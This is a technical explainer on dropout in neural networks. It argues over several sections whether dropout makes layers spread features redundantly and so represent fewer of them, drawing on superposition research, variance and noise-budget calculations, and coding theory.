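# Dropout as a capacity constraint: how random unit deactivation reduces the number of features a network represents

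## Dropout, features and the two meanings of capacity

Dropout is a technique for training neural networks that switches off a random selection of units at each training step and leaves all of them on after training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance patterns in its training data and then do worse on new data. Most of the theory of dropout concerns its effect on overfitting. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have asked how dropout changes the number of distinct properties of the input that a layer represents. One proposed answer is that the number falls, because a network trained with dropout spreads each property over several units, so the layer can represent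 fewer of them.

### The procedure

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A layer of width h has h units, and each unit outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

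With dropout on a hidden layer, each training step begins with a random draw. For every unit j the procedure draws a number m_j, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The probability p is the dropout rate, and the list of draws is the mask. The procedure multiplies each activation a_j by m_j, which silences the dropped units, and divides the result by 1 − p, so that the next layer receives

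ã_j = m_j a_j / (1 − p).

Training then updates the weights as usual, but with only the surviving units, and uses a new mask for the next training example. At test time there is no mask and no rescaling.

A unit survives with probability 1 − p, so dividing its output by 1 − p when it survives keeps its mean output over many masks equal to its normal value, a_j. Dropout adds variance of λa_j², where λ = p/(1 − p) is the dropout factor. At p = 0.5, a unit outputs either zero or twice its normal value, and λ is 1. At p = 0.9, it outputs zero nine times out of ten and ten times its normal value otherwise, and λ is 9.

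Hinton and colleagues did the rescaling at the other end: they trained without it and halved the outgoing weights at test time. The longer journal paper, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, notes that the two versions are equivalent once one adjusts the learning rate and the initial weights. (A trap for anyone comparing formulas: p in that paper is the probability of keeping a unit.)

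Dropout was originally meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific other units. Co-adapted units can fit the training set very well and fail on new data. If any of its partners may be missing at the next step, a unit has to be useful in many different contexts. Dropout was also justified as a form of model averaging. A layer of h units has 2^h possible masks, each of which picks out a smaller network. These networks share their weights, so the full network at test time roughly averages all of them with the computation of one. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard feedforward network without extra tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues got about 130 by dropping half the hidden units and limiting the size of each unit's incoming weights, and about 110 by also dropping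 a fifth of the pixels. On a 1,000-class version of the ImageNet photograph benchmark, dropout in one layer reduced a single network's error from 48.6% to 42.4%.

Srivastava and colleagues also looked at what the units had learned by training two autoencoders (networks that reproduce their own input) on MNIST, each with 256 hidden units. The two had similar test errors, but without dropout no single unit seemed to detect anything meaningful, while with half the units dropped during training, the units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. They compared the units by eye and assumed that a feature should appear in a single unit.

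### Features as directions

Interpretability research has since stopped assuming that each feature has its own unit. The standard reference is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The activations of a layer's h units are the coordinates of a point in an h-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French, and the layer represents it as a direction in that space. If feature i has the value x_i and the direction w_i, the layer's activation is the sum x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + … over all the features present. A feature with a unit to itself is the special case in which w_i lies along that unit's axis. Part of the evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding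 the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. Like dropout, ReLU acts on each unit separately, and they explained that this makes the unit axes special among all the directions in the space, so features might line up with units.

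It is still unclear how often features line up with units in real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought they rarely do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units in MLP layers give as sparse a basis of features as a sparse autoencoder does. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It has been the usual tool for finding features that do not line up with units.

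### More features than units

A space of h dimensions has room for only h directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues built a small model to see whether training would ever fit in more. The input x is a list of n feature values, with n larger than h. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The model compresses x into h numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

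a = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀa + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w_i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i, that is, how heavily an error on that feature counts. After training, the length of w_i shows whether the model represents feature i; a length near zero means that it does not.

When the model has two hidden dimensions and five features of unequal importance, the number of features it represents depends on their sparsity, S. When the features are dense (S = 0), the model gives the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon. In the two sparse cases the layer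 represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

Representing more than h features in h dimensions causes interference. To read feature i, the model projects the activation onto w_i, which also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to w_i. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a purely linear model this interference always outweighs the benefit of representing extra features, so the model keeps the h most important features and drops the rest. A ReLU can make the extra features worthwhile because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

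*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which a model stores two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. Each feature is independently 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The activation is x_1 − x_2, and its positive part recovers the first feature and its negative part the second, unless both are active. In that case they cancel and the model outputs 0 for both, so the expected squared error is 2q². If the model instead stores one feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the other, the error is q. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever q is below one half, and a much lower error when features are rare. At q = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without.

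Even when features are sparse and no dropout is applied, a layer that is too narrow for its data leaves some features out. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The share of features represented rose smoothly with width until, at a critical width, all of them were represented. That width grows in proportion to the number of features active at once, up to a logarithmic factor. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to be represented.

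### Polysemantic units without superposition

A polysemantic unit is one that responds to several unrelated features. Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, since there are more features than units to go round, and it is easy to slide from there into treating the two as the same thing. A layer of two units is enough to separate them. Suppose it represents two features, each along its own unit's axis, and then rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Leaving the activation function aside, the units now output

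u_1 = (x_1 − x_2)/√2 and u_2 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2.

Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, and (u_1 + u_2)/√2 recovers x_1 exactly. The two features fit in two dimensions without interference, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to argue that polysemanticity, unlike the angles between feature directions, depends on the choice of coordinates.

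*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) lists redundant encoding under noise such as dropout as one way units become polysemantic without superposition. If a network spreads every feature over several units, each unit ends up responding to several features, so the number of polysemantic units can rise even as the layer represents fewer features in total.

### Two meanings of capacity

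Representational capacity is the number of features a layer can carry at a given accuracy. In the toy model one can even see how the features divide the space. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, a corner of a regular pentagon 2/5, and an absent feature 0. In the example with two hidden dimensions the total is 2 every time: two features at 1, four at 1/2, or five at 2/5. The total can never exceed the width. Greater sparsity lets a feature get by on a smaller share, but the sum to share out stays the same.

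Theory papers on dropout mostly use "capacity" in the sense of statistical learning theory, where it measures how flexible a class of functions is, and so how badly it might overfit. A common measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best function in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 attached to the data, averaged over many such labellings. Gao and Zhou (2014), in *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, proved bounds on this quantity that shrink by a factor of (1 − p)^(k+1) or (1 − p)^((k+1)/2), depending on the type of dropout, for a network with k hidden layers. With three hidden layers and p = 0.5, the factor is 1/16 or 1/4.

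Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) objected in *Dropout* that results of this kind assume a limit on the size of the weights, which dropout alone does not directly impose. They bounded the gap between training error and true error using the penalty, of strength λ, that dropout itself adds to the loss, and this is what they mean by "capacity control".

Neither result directly concerns how many features a trained layer represents. Rademacher complexity is defined for a class of functions and a sample of data, whereas the number of features is a property of one layer of one trained network. The toy model shows how different the two can be. Its narrow layers leave out features because they have too few dimensions, not because of anything to do with overfitting.

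Srivastava and colleagues' practical advice is closer to the representational sense. They expected dropout to reduce a network's capacity because only a fraction 1 − p of the units is present at any step. If h units are best for a layer without dropout, they recommended at least h/(1 − p) with it, which means twice the width at p = 0.5 and ten times at p = 0.9. In one experiment consistent with this, very high dropout rates in a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units raised both training and test error, a sign of underfitting. At p = 0.9 the test error on MNIST was 2.7%, and it fell to 1.7% in a network with 2,560 units in the first two hidden layers and 5,120 in the last. But nobody counted the features in these networks, and having fewer units at each training step could hurt for other reasons, such as noisier weight updates.

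### The account in four steps

The argument that dropout reduces the number of features a layer represents has four steps. First, because any unit may be deactivated during training, the network spreads each feature over several units. Second, a feature spread over several units uses more of the layer's representational capacity. Third, less capacity is left for other features, so the layer stops representing those that lower the loss least. Fourth, the effect depends on width, because a wide layer has enough capacity for the redundancy and a narrow one does not.

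In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues reported that dropout cut the estimated number of features in small networks by up to half, with the sharpest falls in the narrow ones. In a preliminary analysis, they proposed that if dropout forces a network to encode features redundantly, this "would consume capacity" and leave less room for other features. They took the idea of redundancy from earlier work on dropout, and the idea that features compete from earlier work on how features share a layer.

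In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues considered the crudest form of redundancy, in which a network protects itself against dropout by keeping many copies of each unit. They dismissed it as a poor solution for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to deal with a noisy channel. A network can also spread a feature over several units that are not copies of one another, and how much capacity the redundancy uses depends on how the feature is spread.

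## Why dropout makes a network spread each feature over several units

Dropout adds variance λa² to a unit's output a. This variance grows with the square of the output, so several small outputs have less total noise than one large output with the same sum. A network trained with dropout can therefore lower its loss by dividing a feature among several units.

### The variance calculation

Suppose a feature is present with strength a and the layer carries it on k units, each of which outputs a/k. The next layer reads the feature by adding up the k outputs. During training it receives

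â = Σ_j m_j (a/k) / (1 − p),

where m_j is unit j's entry in the mask. Each term has mean a/k, so â has mean a for any k. Each term has variance λ(a/k)², and the draws for different units are independent, so the variances add:

Var(â) = k × λ(a/k)² = λa²/k.

At p = 0.5, the dropout factor λ is 1, and the variance is a² with one unit, a²/4 with four and a²/16 with sixteen. Because the mean is correct, the variance is also the expected squared error of the reading. Going from one unit to four removes three quarters of the original variance, and going from four to sixteen removes only another three sixteenths.

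The result is the same if every unit carries the feature at full strength and the next layer takes the average. Larger outputs do not help, because the noise grows in proportion to them. An uneven split does worse than an even one: if the units hold shares c_1, …, c_k that add up to a, the variance is λΣc_j², which is smallest when all the shares are equal. (For linear networks with one hidden layer, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved that the best solution under dropout equalizes the units in a similar way.)

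As k grows, the chance of losing the feature entirely falls much faster than the variance. The feature is lost only if all k units drop out at once, which happens with probability p^k. At p = 0.5, that probability is 1/2 for one unit, 1/16 for four and 1/65,536 for sixteen.

### Frequent small disturbances

One might also expect dropout to have the opposite effect and concentrate each feature on as few units as possible, because a feature spread over more units is disturbed more often. A feature on n units is undisturbed only if all n stay active, which has probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.1, this is 90% for one unit, 66% for four and 19% for sixteen.

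Both probabilities are correct, but they don't measure how much of the feature goes missing. Without rescaling, and with p still at 0.1, a feature on one unit disappears completely at one step in ten. A feature spread over sixteen units loses some part at about four steps in five, but each dropped unit removes only a sixteenth of it. The average amount missing is a tenth of the feature in both cases.

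The better arrangement therefore depends on how the loss counts errors. Squared error favours spreading because it penalises losing the whole feature 256 times as heavily as losing a sixteenth of it. The expected squared shortfall is 0.1a² with one unit and about 0.016a² with sixteen. If the loss rose in proportion to the amount missing, the number of units would make no difference, and if it counted only whether anything was missing, one unit would be best. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, curves upward like squared error as a function of the network's final outputs, so it also penalises noise in them.

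With the rescaling back in place, even a step at which every unit survives introduces an error. At p = 0.5, the next layer then receives 2a instead of a. It receives exactly a only when half the units drop out.

The probability that all n units survive, (1 − p)^n, matters when the next layer needs all of them together. Suppose two units signal a feature when exactly one of them is on. Neither unit is informative by itself, and losing either destroys the signal. Adding more units to such a joint code makes it more fragile. So dropout favours spreading a feature over units that can stand in for one another rather than units that depend on one another.

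### Co-adaptation

The early papers on dropout focused on that kind of dependence, known as co-adaptation. Srivastava and colleagues compared it to a conspiracy, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs all fifty people to play their parts. The same holds for groups of units. If each unit is dropped with probability p = 0.1, a group of fifty stays fully active in about one training step in 200, while at least one of ten groups of five stays fully active in 99.99% of steps.

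Hinton and colleagues' evidence that dropout breaks up co-adaptation was mostly visual. They displayed 100 random units from the first layer of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 500 units. The units trained with dropout looked like simple pen strokes, and those trained without it were hard to interpret. This is weak evidence for spreading, because a unit that detects a stroke by itself looks more like the only unit for a feature than like one of several that share it. Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout in their autoencoders lowered the average activation from about 2.0 to 0.7 and left few units strongly active at once. That would be surprising if dropout simply recruited more units for every feature.

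A more recent method distinguishes joint codes from redundant ones. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) recorded each hidden unit of an MNIST network as either on (+1) or off (−1). They searched for sets of units whose product tracked the network's output, leaving out any unit that only repeated what the rest of a set conveyed. A large set means the output depends on the joint state of many units. As they raised the dropout rate, the sets became smaller and the number of redundant units grew.

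Reing and colleagues found that, with dropout, the output needed fewer units together while more units carried the same information, as expected from p^k and (1 − p)^n. Their description of the representation as "much less distributed" refers to the first change, so it is consistent with spreading each feature over several units. Their method discards the strength of each activation, so it cannot show whether the units share a feature evenly.

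Redundant units can also reduce errors that the dropout masks don't cause. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, derived exact equations for the training of networks with one hidden layer and very many inputs. In their simplest case, two units learn the same target feature from noisy labels, and each unit's weights end up as a multiple of the target direction plus a random part. Without dropout, the two units always train on the same examples, so their random parts are similar and add up in the output. When each unit is active at only 68% of steps, the random parts are less alike and partly cancel. The test error is then lower, even though each unit matches the target less closely than it does without dropout.

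### Removing units from trained networks

A network that spreads each feature over several units should keep working after losing a few of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit here is a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Switching off one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. For more than half the units in the fifth convolutional layer, switching off the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class.

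Zhou and colleagues then trained the network again, dropping half the units in that layer at each step. Throughout the layer, removing a single unit now did much less damage to the class it affected most. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, single units became more important. It seems that dropout pushes the network to spread information within the layer where it is applied, and that the network can compensate by concentrating information elsewhere.

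This is the most direct comparison of a layer with and without dropout, but it measures classes, not features. "Bedroom" probably depends on many features, and a unit can also matter less because the layer has lost information. The new network was 2% less accurate overall, and fewer units in its fifth layer matched a recognisable visual concept. Batch normalization, which standardises activations during training, also reduced the class information in single units, so dropout is not the only possible cause of such a change.

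Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that dropout encourages a network to make only as many copies of each feature as it needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training. If so, a network trained at p = 0.2 should tolerate the loss of about a fifth of its units but fail when more are removed. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either the true labels or randomly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. They removed increasing numbers of units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

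All the networks lost little accuracy up to the dropout rate they were trained with. Beyond that rate, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, as the argument predicts. The networks trained on true labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three dropout rates.

In the variance calculation, each additional unit reduces the noise a little further, so the calculation gives no point at which spreading should stop. In practice, spreading probably stops when the next unit would be more useful for representing another feature. This could explain the difference in robustness between the networks trained on true labels and those trained on shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so the networks with shuffled labels may have had few units to spare. They did not measure this, and the experiment included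 no network trained without dropout, so it is unclear how much of the robustness on true labels, if any, came from dropout.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, varied the dropout rates during training and testing independently. Their MNIST networks had two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units. To find the limit of robustness, they trained on 10,000 to 60,000 images and looked for the point above which more training data raised the test loss instead of lowering it.

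Networks trained at a dropout rate of 0.1 reached their limit at a test rate of about 0.6. Training at about 0.25 raised the limit to 0.7. More dropout in training therefore made the networks more robust, but they stopped learning at training rates above roughly 0.7. Pan and colleagues also found that accuracy declined too gradually to mark a clear limit, so features do not suddenly disappear at 0.6.

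The large margin at a training rate of 0.1 suggests that much of the redundancy would exist even without dropout. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports similar redundancy in image networks, where many random subsets of a layer's units do about as well as the whole layer on new tasks. In one ResNet-50, a random tenth of a layer's units gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full layer's. That network was trained on images altered to fool it, and a network with ordinary training was much less redundant. A network's ability to survive the removal of units is therefore evidence about dropout only when the comparison includes networks trained at different dropout rates.

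### Codes, copies and spare units

The idea that unreliable units produce redundancy is older than dropout. In 1992, Judd and Munro trained networks whose hidden units made random errors (*Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*). Training with errors moved the patterns of hidden-unit activity for different inputs further apart, and higher error rates increased the distance. Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If two patterns differ in many places, a few errors cannot turn one into the other, even when the units are not copies of one another.

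However, some networks trained with dropout do produce near-copies. In an experiment in *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), a network learned to imitate a target network with ten inputs and a single hidden unit. With dropout, the input weights of all its hidden units ended up pointing in only two directions, which did not happen without dropout. Units whose input weights share a direction respond to the same property of the input. This is called condensation, and *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) lists dropout as one of several explanations for it. Very small initial weights can also make units line up, so condensation alone does not prove that dropout had an effect.

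In Mori and Mignacco's equations, strong dropout can make hidden units copies of one another even when there are several features to learn. The network had as many hidden units as the target had features. With little or no dropout, each unit eventually aligned mainly with one feature. Above a critical dropout rate, every unit stayed equally aligned with every feature. In the limit of a very low learning rate, all the units have identical weights, proportional to the sum of the target directions. Such a layer spreads every feature over every unit but can detect only the features' sum, so it cannot tell them apart.

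In the imitation experiment, the target contained only one feature, so copying it across the extra units displaced no other feature. The variance calculation likewise treats k units as available and covers only how to divide one feature among them. If a layer has sixteen units and one feature to represent, using all sixteen cuts the noise to a sixteenth and displaces nothing. The proposal by Bereska and colleagues that redundancy takes capacity away from other features therefore does not follow from the incentive to spread alone.

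## What redundancy costs

Spreading a feature over several units reduces its dropout noise, but those units also carry other features. If a layer already represents as many features as it has units, spreading the features differently across the units does not lower the noise. Either the layer represents fewer features or each one stays noisy.

### The noise budget

Suppose a layer of h units represents n features, with n no larger than h. The feature directions have length one and are at right angles, and the feature values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and mean square 1 (statisticians call such inputs whitened). Each feature then adds 1, on average, to the sum of the squared activations, so the sum is n. If the layer spreads the features evenly, every unit has a mean squared activation of n/h, and dropout adds noise of variance λn/h to it. The next layer reads a feature as a weighted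 sum of the units. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the reading has the same noise variance as a single unit:

noise per feature = λn/h

total noise = λn²/h.

With 64 units and p = 0.5, the noise per feature is 1 when the layer represents 64 features, which is as strong as the feature itself. It falls to 0.25 for 16 features and 0.06 for four.

Spreading a given set of features evenly across all units minimizes the total noise. For a linear autoencoder with one hidden layer, Mianjy and colleagues showed that dropout adds a penalty of λΣ_j‖u_j‖⁴ to the loss, where u_j is the weight vector of unit j. For a given total of squared weights, the penalty is smallest when every unit has an equal share. With n perpendicular features of length one and h hidden units, that minimum is λn²/h. For 16 features and 64 units, the penalty is 4λ when the features are spread evenly, compared with 16λ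 when each feature has its own unit and the other 48 units are idle.

Every additional feature also makes the existing ones noisier. Going from 16 to 17 features raises the total noise by 0.52, of which 0.27 is noise in the new feature and 0.25 is extra noise in the other sixteen.

If the next layer can tolerate noise of at most t per feature, the layer can represent up to th/λ features. For t = 0.25 and h = 64 units, the limit is 64 features at p = 0.2, 16 at p = 0.5 and only one at p = 0.9. Mild dropout may therefore not reduce the number of features at all. The calculation also doesn't show whether a network drops features when the noise exceeds t. It could keep all 64 and represent them less accurately, depending on how much each feature lowers the loss.

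The estimate is probably too pessimistic for sparse features. If only k features are active, each with strength 1 and spread evenly over all h units, the noise in every reading has variance λk/h. With four of 64 features active and p = 0.5, the variance is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The 60 inactive features have the same noise, so in a plain weighted sum the total squared error is still as large as the total signal. But a ReLU with a negative bias can remove most of the noise from the inactive features, because that noise is much smaller than an active feature's value of 1.

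### Rotating a full layer

If a layer with 64 features on 64 units rotates the features so that each is spread over all the units, instead of giving each its own unit, the total noise in a feature's reading stays the same. At p = 0.5, the noise that a feature causes in its own reading falls from 1 to 1/64, but each of the other 63 features now adds 1/64, so the total is still 1.

The extra noise appears because perpendicular features stay separate only while all the units are present. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees over two units, the next layer recovers x_1 from the sum of the outputs, where x_2 cancels. If the first unit drops out and the second is doubled, x_2 no longer cancels and the next layer gets x_1 + x_2. Shi and colleagues call this kind of contamination cross-talk. Without the rotation, x_1 would be either missing or doubled, and the average squared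 error would be the same.

Mathematicians have studied the same problem as the loss of coefficients in a frame, a set of vectors that describes a signal with more numbers than it needs. Au-Yeung (2013), in *Signal recovery and frames that are robust to erasure*, analysed a signal of n values spread evenly over h coefficients, of which a random half are deleted and the rest doubled, as in dropout at p = 0.5. The average error, relative to the length of the signal, is at most a constant times √(n log n / h), so it becomes small when h is much larger than n. The mean squared error is exactly n/h of the signal's squared length, which agrees with the noise budget. *Frame potential for finite-dimensional Banach spaces* (2018) shows that even spreading also minimises the largest possible error from losing a single coefficient, keeping it down to n/h.

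The simplest frame of this kind repeats each of the n values the same number of times; *Frame expansions with erasures* calls it the trivial frame. If the next layer applies the same weighted sum whichever units are missing, this frame has the same mean squared error as any more elaborate way of spreading the features evenly. The more elaborate frames become useful only if later layers can detect which units have dropped out and correct for it.

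### Dropout as a noisy channel

Information theory gives the limit for the best possible correction. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treated a layer as a communication channel with a capacity C, the greatest amount of information it can pass on reliably. (This is a third meaning of capacity, in bits rather than features.) If the network has no redundancy, each dropout layer removes a share p of the information that is left, and after L layers the capacity is about

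C(1 − p)^L.

With an error-correcting code, the network can restore the lost values before the next dropout layer, and the capacity stays at about

C(1 − p).

With four dropout layers at p = 0.5, a network keeps 1/16 of its original capacity if the losses build up over the layers, and 1/2 if redundancy prevents this. With a single dropout layer there is no difference. Even the best code loses a fraction p of the capacity, so redundancy cannot eliminate the loss entirely.

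The proof in the supplement treats the units as independent channels and bounds the capacity from both sides. For the lower bound, suppose units output zero only when dropped. Every zero then marks a loss and every other value arrives intact, so a share 1 − p of the information gets through. Giving up zero as a signal reduces capacity only slightly if the units are precise. A unit with 8 bits loses less than 0.1%. For the upper bound, Marshall and Kirchner compared dropout with an erasure channel, which marks every lost value with a special symbol. Replacing those symbols with zeros reproduces dropout, so dropout cannot have the higher capacity. The capacity of the erasure channel is C(1 − p), a rate that known codes can reach, as *On Achievable Rates of Line Networks with Generalized Batched Network Coding* (2021) notes.

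The lower bound requires an encoding that ReLU networks do not naturally use. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its feature is absent, and the next layer receives the same zero when the unit is dropped.

The supplement also presents its result as applying to many dropout layers, but the theorem covers only one. Work on communication networks supports the extension, but only under certain conditions. *Coding Schemes for Line Networks*, by Pakzad, Fragouli and Shokrollahi, studies a chain of links that each lose some packets. The losses accumulate if the intermediate nodes only forward what they receive, but the chain can reach the capacity of its weakest link if every node decodes the message and encodes it again. This scheme requires each node to store the whole message, and the rate approaches that capacity only for long messages. A neural network has to decode and re-encode using only the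 h numbers in one layer, and it has to learn the decoder.

Marshall and Kirchner tested whether training can produce such a scheme. They trained a very deep network with dropout to preserve information about its input, and estimated how much of that information each layer retained. After training, this information no longer decayed exponentially with depth. The result shows that a network can learn error correction on a task designed to require it, but it does not identify the code the network learned or show that ordinary training produces it.

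### What the eigenspectra show

To look for redundancy in a more ordinary network, Marshall and Kirchner trained an autoencoder based on ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each layer, they calculated the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest. If a layer spreads 16 equally strong features over 64 units, it has 16 equal eigenvalues followed by 48 zeros. A code without redundancy uses all 64 directions, and its eigenvalues decline slowly or not at all.

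The eigenvalues fell roughly as i^α, where i is their rank. Without dropout, the exponent α was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle of the network and fell again to −1 or lower at the end. When Marshall and Kirchner raised the dropout rate, up to 80%, α generally fell, so the variance was concentrated in fewer directions. At high rates, the spectra of the middle and later layers also began to look like steps, as expected from an error-correcting code. Marshall and Kirchner suspected that the steps were not sharp because the code was partly nonlinear, though they noted that a less than optimal code would look similar.

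Random projections of the activations also explained more of the variance in the input as the dropout rate rose. Information about the input was therefore easier to find in an arbitrary direction, as expected if the representation had become more redundant.

These results are consistent with dropout making the code more redundant, but they do not show that dropout spreads each feature over more units. Rotating the activations leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so 16 features on 16 units, with the other 48 idle, have the same eigenvalues as 16 features rotated to spread over all 64. The eigenvalues also can't be used to count features in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units, because a layer never has more eigenvalues than units.

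Marshall and Kirchner also estimated that a steep spectrum reduces capacity by about |α|h log(h/e). For 64 units of 16 bits each and α = −1, this is a loss of 292 of the 1,024 bits. The derivation seems to overstate the loss by a factor of two, because it uses variances where it should use standard deviations.

### Copies and ideal codes

The number of features that redundancy displaces depends heavily on the code. If each feature is copied across seven units, 64 units have room for nine features, and dropout at p = 0.5 removes all copies of a given feature in one step in 128 on average. An ideal erasure code could in principle keep 32 units' worth of information in the same 64 units, more than three times as much. Such codes also exist for real numbers. *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* describes harmonic frames, which can spread 32 values over 64 coefficients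 so that any 32 of the coefficients are enough to recover all the values. These frames are closely related to the Reed–Solomon codes used in digital communication.

However, 32 is an average. With 64 units, the number that survive varies from step to step with a standard deviation of four and is below 32 on 45% of steps, so a narrow layer needs a safety margin. The table compares several codes for 64 units at p = 0.5. The third column assumes that the next layer always uses the same weighted sum. The last column assumes that the next layer has information about which units are missing and can decode perfectly.

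| Code | Features | Noise per feature | Steps at which all features are recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per feature | 64 | 1.00 | almost none |
| Seven copies of each | 9 | 0.14 | 93% |
| Ten copies of each | 6 | 0.10 | 99.4% |
| Ideal code | 32 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Ideal code with a margin | 23 | 0.36 | 99.2% |

If all the features have to survive at 99% of steps, copying leaves room for six features and the ideal code for 23. But to decode the ideal code perfectly, a network would have to solve a different set of equations for each pattern of missing units, and for some patterns the equations are so similar that solving them greatly amplifies any other noise. Copies are far easier to decode. If a feature is never negative, the network can read its value by taking the largest of its copies.

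There is some evidence that networks learn copies. *Implicit regularization of dropout* reports that input weights align, and it offers a simple reason. Suppose the contributions of two ReLU units must sum to a target output. Dropout penalises the square of each contribution, so any part of one that the other cancels adds to the penalty without changing the sum. The penalty is lowest when both contributions are proportional to the target, which makes the units copies of each other up to scale. As *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* points out, one ReLU unit can replace two whose input weights have the same direction, so the second adds no new feature.

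The argument covers a single output, but the same tendency appeared in a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. *Implicit regularization of dropout* counted the distinct directions of the units' input weights, treating directions with a similarity above 0.95 as one, and the count tended to be lower with dropout. If this is typical, the number of features real networks lose to redundancy may be closer to what they would lose with copies than with an ideal code. The step-like spectra can't distinguish the two, because copies also produce a step.

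### More polysemantic units and less superposition

Since redundancy can make one unit respond to several features, one might expect dropout to increase superposition. It can do the opposite. Suppose a layer of four units represents four features without dropout, one on each unit. No unit is polysemantic, and the layer has one feature per unit. With dropout, suppose it keeps only two features, x_1 and x_2, and spreads them as follows:

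u_1 = u_2 = (x_1 + x_2)/2

u_3 = u_4 = (x_1 − x_2)/2.

All four units are now polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the layer represents only two features and their directions are perpendicular. Losing the other two features has reduced the noise in each remaining one from λ to λ/2.

Redundant units do not have to be polysemantic. Two units for x_1 alone and two for x_2 alone would have the same noise. Mixing the features becomes useful when the next layer can detect missing units. If the four units output x_1, x_2, x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, the next layer can recover both features from any two of them. At p = 0.5, this makes both features recoverable at 69% of steps, compared with 56% for separate copies.

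Dropout can also reduce superposition without eliminating it. Marshall and Kirchner calculated that, without noise, an ideal code for features that are absent 90% of the time needs about 0.13 units per feature at 16 bits of precision. Sixty-four units could then hold nearly 500 features. Dropout at p = 0.5 would halve that number, still leaving almost four features per unit.

The literature is confusing on this point because papers use the same words differently. Bereska and colleagues use "polysemantic" and "superposition" in their usual senses, but Marshall and Kirchner apply both terms to the code of a whole layer. In their "polysemantic" code, units overlap in what they respond to, but each input has its own pattern of activity. In their "superposition" code, the match between inputs and activations is one-to-many. They illustrate dropout with a polysemantic code that can recover from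 the loss of a unit and a superposition code that cannot.

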